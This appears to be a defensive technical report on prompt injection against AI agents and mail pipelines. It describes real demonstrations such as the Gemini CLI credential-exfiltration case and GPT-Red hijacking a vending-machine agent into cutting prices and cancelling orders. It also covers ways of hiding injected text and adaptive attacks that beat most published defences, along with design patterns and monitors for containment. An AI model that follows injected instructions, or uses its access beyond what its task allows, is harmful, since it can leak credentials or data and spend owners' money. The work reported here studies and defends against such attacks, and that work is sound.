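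An automated workflow ran Gemini over the text of new issues to label them, on a machine that also held a file of Google Cloud credentials. The workflow's developers had tried to limit the agent to two tools, one for reading files and one for printing text. Lisichkin first tried using only those tools, having the agent read the credentials and print them to the log in small pieces, but the model couldn't keep track beyond about 900 characters of a token more than 3,000 characters long.

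Then, during testing, the agent ran a Python command that the limit should have blocked. The workflow set the limit using a setting name that the current version of Gemini CLI no longer supported, so the program ignored it and, because the workflow ran it in its most permissive mode, allowed every tool. An injected command could therefore send the credentials file to the attacker while the job was still running. The file gave access to one account in the cloud project. That account could impersonate all the others, including one that could edit the whole project.

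Lisichkin proved this in a copy of the workflow, where he relaxed the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) so that the model would reliably attempt the command. His test shows that the broken limit and the excessive permission gave an attacker a route from an issue to the project, but it doesn't show how often the real prompt would have let an injection through. He argues that an attacker could have practised in a private copy until some wording worked, and Radware's experience with ShadowLeak supports him.

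Google said the project was a sandbox used only for this automation. But the excessive permission came from a setup script that Google offered to other organisations, some of which may have run it on more important projects. Google restored the limit on tools, hid the credentials file from the agent and narrowed the permission in the script. The corrected script doesn't change projects set up with the old one, so anyone who used the old script should check their project's permissions.

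### Demonstrations, real attacks and known harm

All four attacks are demonstrations by researchers who reported them before publishing.

| Attack | Where the researchers showed it | Reported | Fixed | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | None named |
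| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | None named |
| Gemini CLI | A lab copy with a relaxed prompt | 11 June 2026 | First changes by 17 June, confirmed 14 August 2026 | None named |

However, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, states that data theft occurred before the patch. This is weak evidence of a real theft, because the monitor labels the summary as AI-generated and Radware's own report describes only demonstrations. The lack of known victims is also fairly weak evidence that there were none, since ShadowLeak would have left the victim nothing to notice.

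Evidence about real attackers comes mostly from the public web, where injections are easy to count. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each, for *AI threats in the wild* (2026). Software looked for typical injection phrases, Gemini judged whether each was an actual injection or, for example, part of an article about the subject, and people checked the results. Most of the actual injections were pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, or attempts to keep AI tools away. Google saw few attempts at data theft and no significant use of methods researchers had published in 2025.

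Google reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it doesn't give the number of cases. The rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

In an independent count, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot and found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or roughly eight in a million. With two further sources, the study collected 15,387 injections. Only 13 were meant to extract data, though customer-support agents were among the main targets of those. About 8,900 were meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage, and thousands more were meant to protect content or expose bots. Site operators had placed 78% of the injections. Much of this activity comes from website owners resisting automated data collection, and is more a nuisance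 than a sign of widespread crime.

The injections are repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint, which did its own search, sees shared templates as a sign of organised tooling. Some of the repetition may just be site owners copying a line they saw elsewhere.

Both counts come from searching public pages for known phrases, so they probably miss the attacks that would most worry a mail pipeline's owner. An attack on the supplier would arrive in private mail, and it could be worded, like Aim Labs' e-mail, to avoid sounding like an instruction to an AI system.

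Criminals have begun to use prompt injection in e-mail. On 7 October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign, which Infosecurity Magazine reported the same month. Each e-mail carried a password-protected attachment for the human recipient, which would lead to stolen credentials or malware, and hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the message, the assistant's summary might present it as genuine or urgent. In another example, an invoice e-mail contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task, which was to change a supplier's payment details.

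This is stronger evidence of criminal intent than a web page containing an instruction to write a poem. But Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Infosecurity Magazine doesn't mention anyone losing money or data to it. The conventional lure would have worked without AI, so even a confirmed loss wouldn't prove that the injection caused it.

### Cleaning text before the model reads it

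Many of these injections are crude enough for ordinary code to remove before they reach the model. In the mailbox example, the supplier should delete text that a human reader couldn't see, record where each piece of text came from, and pass each step only the fields it needs.

Hidden text comes first. Barracuda found four common ways of hiding it in e-mails:

- comments in the HTML, the code that formats a page or message
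- text that the styling makes invisible
- text encoded as a string of letters and digits
- zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen

The code has to lay out the message as a mail program would and keep only the text a reader could see, because deleting whatever the HTML declares hidden isn't enough. Khodayari and colleagues found 281 injections that the HTML declared hidden, compared with 2,397 in text with too little contrast to read, 1,860 behind other parts of the page and 1,802 outside the visible area (one injection can use several methods).

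This has to happen before the code converts the message to plain text. A simple converter removes the HTML tags and keeps everything between them, so hidden instructions look like ordinary sentences. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 web pages in four formats, with a different injection on each page. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% on HTML. Errors explain part of that gap, because a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly when the page was too long for the model. But the rate was also 1.1% for a structured snapshot of the rendered page, which produced few errors, so converting pages to plain text does seem to make injections more effective.

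Those percentages are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Most of the injections in the sample came from people who had not tuned them to a particular system, whereas Radware went from failing every time to succeeding every time by revising one e-mail.

Many e-mails contain both an HTML version and a plain-text version, and the sender can make them differ. The supplier should pick one, clean it and show the same cleaned version to the model and to any clerk who reviews the case. Hidden text alone doesn't prove bad intent, since newsletters often hide a line that appears only in the inbox preview. Deleting hidden text and logging the deletion is safer than rejecting the message.

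The second change is to label text by origin. The code records whether each piece came from a customer, staff or the order database. It can put these labels in the prompt, with tags around the customer's message and an instruction to treat anything between them as material to process. David C agrees that this can make injection harder. The code must remove any copy of the closing tag from the message, or a sender could end the marked region early, much as the quotation mark did in SQL.

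Labels in the prompt still depend on the model using them correctly. Reddy and Gujral recommend them, but in their theoretical comparison of defences against EchoLeak, tagging alone doesn't stop the automatic leak. The code should therefore also keep the labels outside the prompt. Then, whatever the model writes, there is a record that a refund decision came from a prompt containing customer text, and later checks can use it.

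The third change removes most of the customer's text from the pipeline altogether. In the naive version, the second prompt repeats Ms Brandt's whole message. Instead, the first model call could return three fields:

```
{"category": "refund", "order_number": "48213",
 "reason": "damaged"}
```

The code accepts only five digits as an order number and only words from a short list as a category or reason. The second prompt then contains these values, the refund rule and the order record, but no sentences from the customer's message. An injection can still corrupt the first call, but it can pass on only a choice from the list and a number. The supplier's replies are less personal as a result. If Ms Brandt had also asked whether the box should have been wet, the letter wouldn't answer her.

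Cleaning removes the tricks that depend on a difference between what people see and what the model reads, but an attacker doesn't need them. EchoLeak's wording passed as ordinary business instructions, so a cleaner that kept all visible text would have kept it. Radware recommends cleaning e-mail but considers it far less effective when an attacker manipulates an agent into misusing its own access. Blocking known phrases doesn't solve the problem because, as David C points out, attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

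An attacker can still influence which answer from the short list the first call returns. If a sender gets it to return "damaged" for a gasket that arrived whole, the rest of the pipeline works correctly and pays out €38.90. The sender could have got the same money without an injection, by falsely claiming that the gasket was damaged.

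## Choosing a structure that limits what a fooled model can do

The supplier can't stop customers from lying about torn gaskets, but it can build the pipeline so that an injection gains a sender no more than a lie would. To do so, it has to assume that the model will sometimes follow the attacker's instructions, and limit the actions the model's output can trigger.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. The system must also prevent the model's output from causing harm later, for example through a link that leaks data. The researchers doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models, so they propose six patterns for narrower agents, each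 of which gains safety by giving up some tasks.

Taken literally, the principle would rule out the mailbox example, because the supplier wants a customer's message to trigger a refund. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues consider tasks like this, where outside text has to drive an action, to be the deepest open problem in the field (*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, 2026). A workable compromise is to let outside text trigger only a few outcomes, each of which the owner would accept for any sender who met the conditions.

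### Six patterns

In an action selector, the model matches a request to one of a few prepared actions and never receives the result. A shop's chatbot might only be able to link to the customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. Injections in stored data can't influence the model because it never reads that data. A manipulated request can still select the wrong action, so every prepared action has to be safe for anyone who can send a request to trigger. The design also loses much of the flexibility people want from a language model, since it can't handle requests the developers didn't foresee.

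Plan-then-execute suits an assistant with a trusted user. The model writes a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text, and software then runs the list. If the user wants today's schedule sent to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and send an e-mail to the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a step or change that address, but it can rewrite the body of the e-mail. Even if a plan has only two commands, one to find files and one to move them, an injection could make the assistant move confidential files to a public network drive. The pattern also fails when the result of one step has to determine the next.

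Map-reduce gives each document its own model call and then combines the answers. An agent that collects a month's invoices would make one call per file, and each call could answer only whether that file is an invoice. A malicious file could be wrongly counted as an invoice, as a forged invoice could, but it can't affect how the model treats the other files. The combining step must either use no model or accept only answers too narrow to contain an instruction. The developer therefore has to know in advance what to ask about each document, and no call can compare two documents directly.

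The dual model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, separates planning from reading. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives outside text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, and the privileged model uses only the variable's name. For example, the privileged model can request an e-mail to the address in the variable, and the code fills in the address when it makes the call. Injected text never reaches the privileged model, but it can still corrupt the variable's contents. If the quarantined model drafts a reply, an attacker can influence the whole draft and hide in it anything else from that model's prompt. The privileged model also can't adjust its plan to text it doesn't receive.

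Code then execute takes this further by having the model write a complete program from the trusted request, including calls to tools and to quarantined models. A program can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle more varied tasks than a fixed list. But an injection can still alter the contents of an e-mail that the program was going to send anyway. The model also has to write a correct program before it knows what the data looks like.

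Context minimisation limits the effect of hostile text in a user's request. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to get a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, software deletes the request, and the model writes its answer from the query's results alone. The customer can still influence the query, and the answer can't address anything the query left out.

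Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten example applications and recommend combining patterns, because no single pattern is likely to suffice everywhere. They reason about these designs but don't measure them, so their work doesn't show how many real requests a given pattern would reject.

### Reference monitors and information-flow control

A pattern protects a pipeline only if software enforces it. A reference monitor is ordinary code that checks every action against a policy and that the model can't bypass. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to a 1972 study by J. P. Anderson for the US Air Force. The study required a monitor to run on every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. The natural place for a monitor in a pipeline is the tool call, because the model's output has no outside effect until software acts on it.

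A monitor that checks only the proposed action can't determine whether an amount of €38.90 came from the supplier's order record or from a customer's message. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. The system then refuses any action that would let data flow where its labels forbid.

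Software has to keep these labels when it combines data. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the result always takes the stricter label. If Ms Brandt and the staff may read her order record, but only staff may read a note on profit margins, then only staff may read a text based on both. If either source was untrusted, the result is untrusted too. Software can't reliably tell which sentences in a prompt influenced the model, so the output gets the strictest label of anything in the prompt.

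### How CaMeL, FIDES and Progent work

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, applies code then execute to a general assistant.

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs something from outside text, such as an address in an e-mail, it calls a quarantined model.
3. The interpreter attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it, and passes this record on to anything computed from the value.
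4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. If the policy doesn't clearly allow the call, the system can ask the user to confirm it.

An injection can't add a tool call, because the program existed before the model read any outside text. If an injection corrupts a value, the record still shows that the value came from an untrusted source.

In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the planning model works in the usual agent loop and chooses each step as it goes, instead of fixing the plan in advance. Software hides from the model anything that would make its context less trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both systems as versions of the dual model pattern.

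Suppose a user asks FIDES to check the three latest e-mails and add any requested meeting to the calendar. The mail tool returns the e-mails, and software stores each untrusted field, such as the body, in a variable. The planning model sees only the variables' names. It uses a quarantined model to check for a meeting request and restricts that model's answer to yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting's details into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

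The system checks a policy before making that last call. The strictest policy allows a consequential action only if trusted text alone led to it, so it would block this call because the yes came from someone else's e-mail. FIDES therefore also labels how much information an answer can hold. The owner can decide that a yes or no is too small to carry an instruction and let it lead to a calendar entry, but not allow this for a free-form sentence. A sender can still invent a meeting, but can't make the planning model forward the inbox.

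*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is easier to add to an existing agent because it sits between the agent and its tools and changes nothing else. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool with certain argument values. Software checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule covers.

A language model writes the rules, so it matters how they can change during a task. In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. The model writes the first rules from this request alone, and they allow only a search for that e-mail. The task on the list is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting to Slack. These rules need approval because they widen what the agent may do. After the agent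 looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name, and this change takes effect automatically.

One of the recent e-mails contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the injection fools the model that writes the rules, software holds the new permission for approval because it would widen the agent's powers. The check for wider powers uses no model. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to find out whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't.

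### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024 that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack account. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. Each environment also has attacker tasks, such as sending money to a stranger, and the benchmark places instructions for these in data that the agent's tools return. Pairing user tasks with attacker tasks gives 629 test cases. Software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. Both results matter, since an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

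| System | Agent's model | Successful attacks | User tasks completed | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3 | None of the kinds it is meant to stop | 77%, against 84% undefended | Narisetty and colleagues |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | None, against 152 undefended | About 50%, against 84% undefended | Costa and colleagues |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 1.0%, against 39.9% undefended | Little change | Shi and colleagues |

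CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The figures for FIDES are averages across the four environments, and results varied widely between them. In the banking environment, for example, task completion fell from 99% to 53%. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. FIDES did better with a stronger model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

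This table can't reliably rank the systems, because the tests differed in more than the model. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspection. The kinds of result they discounted include calls the policy had blocked, messages it permitted, and changes to text that didn't affect the agent's actions. Discounting these results is reasonable for a system that controls actions, but altered text could still harm someone who relies on it.

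The researchers also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. A company labelling its own data doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. The researchers also left the restriction to short answers out of the tested version, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. That restriction is probably the most useful part of FIDES for a mail pipeline, but the results give little evidence of how well it works.

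Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from a test in which software approved every expansion of the rules, to imitate a careless user. This makes the test harder, but it also disables Progent's main guarantee, so the result depends heavily on how well GPT-4o wrote rules after reading hostile text. With the initial rules fixed throughout the task, attack success was 2.5%. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, and only 6% of rule changes needed that review.

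GPT-4o was also easy to fool, which left Progent a lot of room to improve security. An undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4 followed only 6.8% of the attacks, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%.

### Attackers who adapt and tasks that change

These results come mostly from fixed sets of attacks, written without knowledge of the defence. Narisetty and colleagues warn that filters looked just as strong on such tests until adaptive attacks, covered in the next section, broke them. A reference monitor should be harder to beat, because persuasive wording doesn't change what its rules allow. But in Progent, a model writes those rules, and an attacker can try to fool that model.

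Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of adaptive attack, including text that told the rule-writing model to permit the tools the attacker needed. Attacks succeeded only slightly more often.

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the exercise with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the writer of the rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and ran everything three times. Without a defence, 25.8% of the standard attacks succeeded, and Progent reduced this to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack that presented the malicious step as already authorised and necessary, to get the model to add it to the rules. Only 2.6% of these attempts succeeded.

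This is mildly encouraging. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, but the researchers suspect that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may partly reflect a weak attack. One of the three environments recorded no successful attacks even without a defence. Across the other two, the average attack success rates are about 39% undefended, 6% with Progent and 4% under the adaptive attack. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on this kind of enforcement, and the study hasn't been peer reviewed. They didn't test attacks that a computer optimises against the defence or that use only permitted actions.

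The protection also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues saw little loss with GPT-4o, so the weaker model probably wrote worse rules.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a newer benchmark, suggests that AgentDojo understates the loss of usefulness. It found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, so a defence that holds the agent to its first plan loses little there. AgentDojo also contains few harmless instructions in outside text, so a defence can do well by ignoring every instruction in that text. On a real shopping site, though, an agent that ignores a request to log in can't finish the purchase.

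Each of AgentDyn's 60 tasks requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues tested ten defences and found almost all either too easy to attack or too restrictive to use. CaMeL was among those that became much less useful because they depend on an initial plan, and *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks. Progent had difficulty generating accurate rules for larger sets of tools.

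In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of this usefulness by checking where important values came from while leaving the order of steps free. Before the agent pays anyone, for example, the recipient must appear in the user's request, in a message from a verified sender whom the user named, or in a protected record. A model selects which of these sources count for each task, using only trusted text. In AgentDyn tests with GPT-4o-mini and no attacks, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence, 36.7% with ROPE, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%.

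Three of the researchers behind ROPE also worked on AgentDyn, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The other systems' poor results are less worrying for a workflow than for an agent. The mailbox example always goes through the same steps, so it loses almost nothing by following a fixed plan.

### What enforcement can't see

A monitor can confirm that an agent is allowed to email the boss, but not that the schedule in the email is right. Progent explicitly doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as steering a user towards one of several legitimate hotels. CaMeL likewise isn't designed to stop an injection that only distorts a summary.

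*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector meant to catch actions that stay within an agent's permissions but depart from its purpose. It compares the agent's behaviour with a profile of what the owner deployed it to do. On more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs, the detector would rank a randomly chosen bad run as more suspicious than a good one about 95% of the time. That is useful for deciding which runs to inspect, but much weaker than a rule that blocks a forbidden payment every time.

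Labels can also be wrong from the start. Most of these systems treat the user's request as trusted, but a user may paste in a paragraph from a hostile web page. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it. The supplier could make a similar mistake by labelling its whole order database as trusted, even though the delivery notes contain text written by customers. The supplier needs to label each field separately and treat unlabelled data as untrusted.

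Private information can leak even when the labels are right. If a program sends a message only when a private record contains a certain value, anyone who sees the message can infer that value, regardless of the message's contents. This is a side channel, a way to infer private data from a system's behaviour. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one of which used an error that the attacker could trigger. FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through the choice or timing of tool calls either. Costa and colleagues argue that full protection would be too restrictive, because the agent could take almost no publicly visible action after reading something private.

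The supplier's error messages could create a side channel. If a query about order 48214 returns "the address doesn't match" and a query about a made-up number returns "no such order exists," a stranger can find out which order numbers are real. The supplier should send the same neutral reply in both cases.

### The mailbox example, redesigned

The supplier doesn't need any of these research systems. CaMeL has a model write a new program for each request because its users' requests can't be predicted. The supplier already knows what it wants done with a complaint about a damaged part, so a developer can write that program once.

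In the new version, a reading model sees the cleaned message and nothing else. It has no tools and no order data, and it may return only a category and an order number. The category list now separates reports of damage from other refund requests, which removes the need for the extra field that gave the reason. For Ms Brandt's message, the model should return this:

```
{"category": "damaged", "order_number": "48213"}
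```

Ordinary code does the rest:

```
order = look_up(order_number)

if order not found
   or sender's address not verified
   or sender's address differs from order.email:
       pass to a clerk, send the neutral reply

else if category is "damaged"
   and message arrived within 30 days of order.delivered
   and order.price is at most €50
   and order has no earlier refund:
       refund order.price
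       send the standard refund letter to order.email

else if category is "delivery":
       send the standard delivery letter to order.email

else:
       pass to a clerk
```

The code checks the format of both fields as before, and the payment key still enforces its own limits in case the code has a bug. The arrival date comes from the supplier's own mail server, because a sender can write any date into a message. The server also verifies the sender's address if the domain's owner has published a policy under DMARC, a standard that helps receiving servers detect forged senders.

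A model no longer decides refunds. The supplier's rule needs a delivery date, a price and a report of damage, and the first two don't require a model. The standard letters contain only fixed sentences and values from the order record, so a customer can't get the supplier to send a false promise or a link. Technical questions go to a clerk. A separate model can draft a reply for the clerk from the message and the public product manuals, but it gets no order data, so it can't leak any.

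The reading model follows the action-selector pattern. Because each call handles a single message, one customer's text can't affect another customer's case. The reading model has only one of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two: it reads untrusted text, but it has no private data and can't act. The pipeline as a whole still has all three, so its safety depends on the checks in the code.

| What a sender tries | First version | Redesigned version |
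|---|---|---|
| Uses an injection to get a refund after the 30 days | The model may approve it, and the code pays | The code compares the dates and doesn't pay |
| Asks about a stranger's order | The sender receives the details | The sender receives the neutral reply |
| Gets the model to write a promise or a link | It may go out in the supplier's name | The standard letters have no room for it |
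| Falsely reports damage to a recent order | The code pays | The code pays, up to €50 and once per order |

The last row shows the main remaining weakness, which exists with or without an injection. The supplier has to decide whether refunding small amounts on the customer's word is good business, just as it would have to if clerks handled the mail.

A dishonest customer could also place many small orders and claim a refund on each. Enough of these claims would use up the daily total, and honest customers would have to wait until someone investigated. An attacker who has taken over a customer's mailbox would pass the sender check. Refunds would still go to the customer's card, but the attacker could read the order details in the letters.

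The sender check also depends on the e-mail address in the order record. Ma and colleagues point out that a record can serve as proof only if the agent can't write unchecked values into it. If the supplier later lets the pipeline update addresses on request, an attacker could get the address on Ms Brandt's order changed and then ask about the order. Address changes should therefore go through the web shop, where customers log in.

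The redesign makes the service less convenient. If one sender in ten wrote from an address other than the one on the order, about 1,000 more messages a month could go to clerks. Some customers will receive a stiff standard letter that leaves half of what they wrote unanswered.

It also doesn't prevent the silent error in Ms Brandt's case. If the reading model picks her March order, the sender check passes because both orders are hers, and the code again finds that the 30 days are over. But her message now goes to a clerk, who can read it and see which gasket set she meant.

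## What model training and filters add, and how to read their test results

In the redesigned mailbox example, a model still reads each message and picks a category. The code around the model limits the damage a wrong category can do, but it doesn't make wrong categories rarer. Developers and security companies try to reduce these errors by training models to ignore instructions in outside text and by adding filters that look for injections before the model acts on them. Agents need this help more than the supplier does, because an agent that browses the web or manages someone's mail can't work from a short list of categories.

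### How the defences work

Most developers train their models to rank instructions by source, which is called an instruction hierarchy. The developer's own rules come first, then the operator's, then the user's, and text from documents or tools has no authority. The training examples include conflicts between sources, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked source. On its own, this training has been a weak defense. Narisetty and colleagues cite attack success rates of 68% and 75% against GPT-4o-mini on two benchmarks, using existing attacks that nobody had adapted to the model.

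Spotlighting marks the outside text in the prompt without changing the model. The tags suggested earlier for the customer's message are its simplest form. Stronger versions put a special character between the words or encode the whole message, so an attacker can't fake the point where the marked text ends. Prompt sandwiching, a related trick, repeats the real task after the outside text.

StruQ, short for structured queries, uses code to put instructions and data in separate fields. It also trains the model on examples where the data field contains an injection and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign trains the model on preferences instead. Each example pairs an input that contains an injection with two answers, one that does the original task and one that follows the injection, and training makes the first more likely than the second.

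A detector is a separate program, often a small language model trained as a classifier, that labels text as safe or as a likely injection. Owners can add one without changing the main model. Anthropic uses what it calls probes in many of its products to inspect tool output before the model acts on it. Some products also have an "auto mode", which adds a second classifier to block dangerous tool calls.

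### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers usually tested these defences on a fixed list of known attacks, and many reported attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised to beat a specific defence.

In each of their automated attacks, software repeatedly proposed a batch of attack texts, scored how close each text came to succeeding, and used the best ones to write the next batch. One version calculated which changes to the text would move the model's output closer to what the attacker wanted. Another trained a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for success, and a third had a language model vary the best attacks. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the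 defences by hand.

Ten of the twelve defences target prompt injection:

| Defence | Method | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the task after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains on separate instruction and data fields | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | A later version of SecAlign | 96% |
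| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The other two defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of a model. Attacks on them succeeded at least 96% of the time. By contrast, the benchmark's ready-made attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on the benchmark its developers had used.

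Many of the successful texts resembled ordinary business notes, which gave detectors the same trouble that Microsoft's filter had with the EchoLeak e-mail. Some texts presented the malicious step as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. This gets around sandwiching because the repeated task now seems to require that step. Attacks on the trained models often imitated the operator's instructions.

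The test of Data Sentinel comes closest to the mailbox example. The model had to classify text, for instance as positive or negative, and the attacker tried to make it label the text as spam or not spam instead. The hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. The attack produced only a label of the kind the supplier's code would accept, with no tool call or suspicious address.

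These attackers had advantages that a customer of the supplier wouldn't have. They could make a great many attempts and use the detectors' confidence scores to see how close they were to succeeding. Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Five of them also helped to develop CaMeL, which takes the rival approach of enforcing rules outside the model, so they may have favoured this result. But Narisetty and colleagues cite another team whose adaptive attack beat StruQ almost every time on one benchmark. It beat SecAlign 88% of the time on that benchmark and 46% on another.

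Detectors can still stop attackers who don't adapt, which has some value because most injections on the public web are crude. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as one limited layer of defense.

### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

Earlier work on image recognition showed that training a model against a fixed set of attacks gives little protection. Training helped more when researchers generated new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI now does something similar with language models.

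OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. GPT-Red practised against a group of defending models that learned at the same time. It earned a reward for each injection that worked, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and still finishing the original task.

GPT-Red became a strong attacker, breaking GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in OpenAI's copy of a public competition, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel a customer's order.

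OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, where the attacker is the user. For indirect injections, which matter more to a pipeline, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

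The averages are low partly because the test attacks came from the same model that had supplied the training attacks, although OpenAI tested in environments it hadn't used for training. An average can also hide a weak spot. One type of direct injection, which imitates the model's own reasoning, had reached a success rate of 95% or more against GPT-5.1. OpenAI says only that the rate for this attack against Sol is now below 10%, which could still be far above 0.05%.

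Collecting more attacks may not help, because a large collection may contain the same attack over and over. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack.

### What the developers' figures count

Developers publish most of their results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. A success rate in a system card can mean the share of all attempts that worked, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. The second figure is usually higher and grows with the number of attempts.

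Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives both figures and compares the model with the earlier Opus 4.8. Each cell in the table below shows successful attempts first, then scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once. The models used extended thinking, meaning they wrote out their reasoning before acting.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
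|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 |
| | | Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 |
| | | Opus 5 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 |
| | | Opus 5 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

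The safeguards are probes in the first two settings and the full auto mode in the browser. The improvement between the two models is large in every setting. But a model's resistance can vary widely between settings. Without safeguards, injections succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 0.45% of attempts when it was writing code and on 29.7% when it was browsing. Newer models aren't always more resistant. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.8 was worse than its predecessor at resisting injections while writing code, which Anthropic reported in its card for Opus 4.8.

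The supplier should look at the column without safeguards. VentureBeat notes that the browser figures with safeguards for Opus 4.8 were for Anthropic's own products. A company that called the model from its own software did not get those safeguards and would have to add its own.

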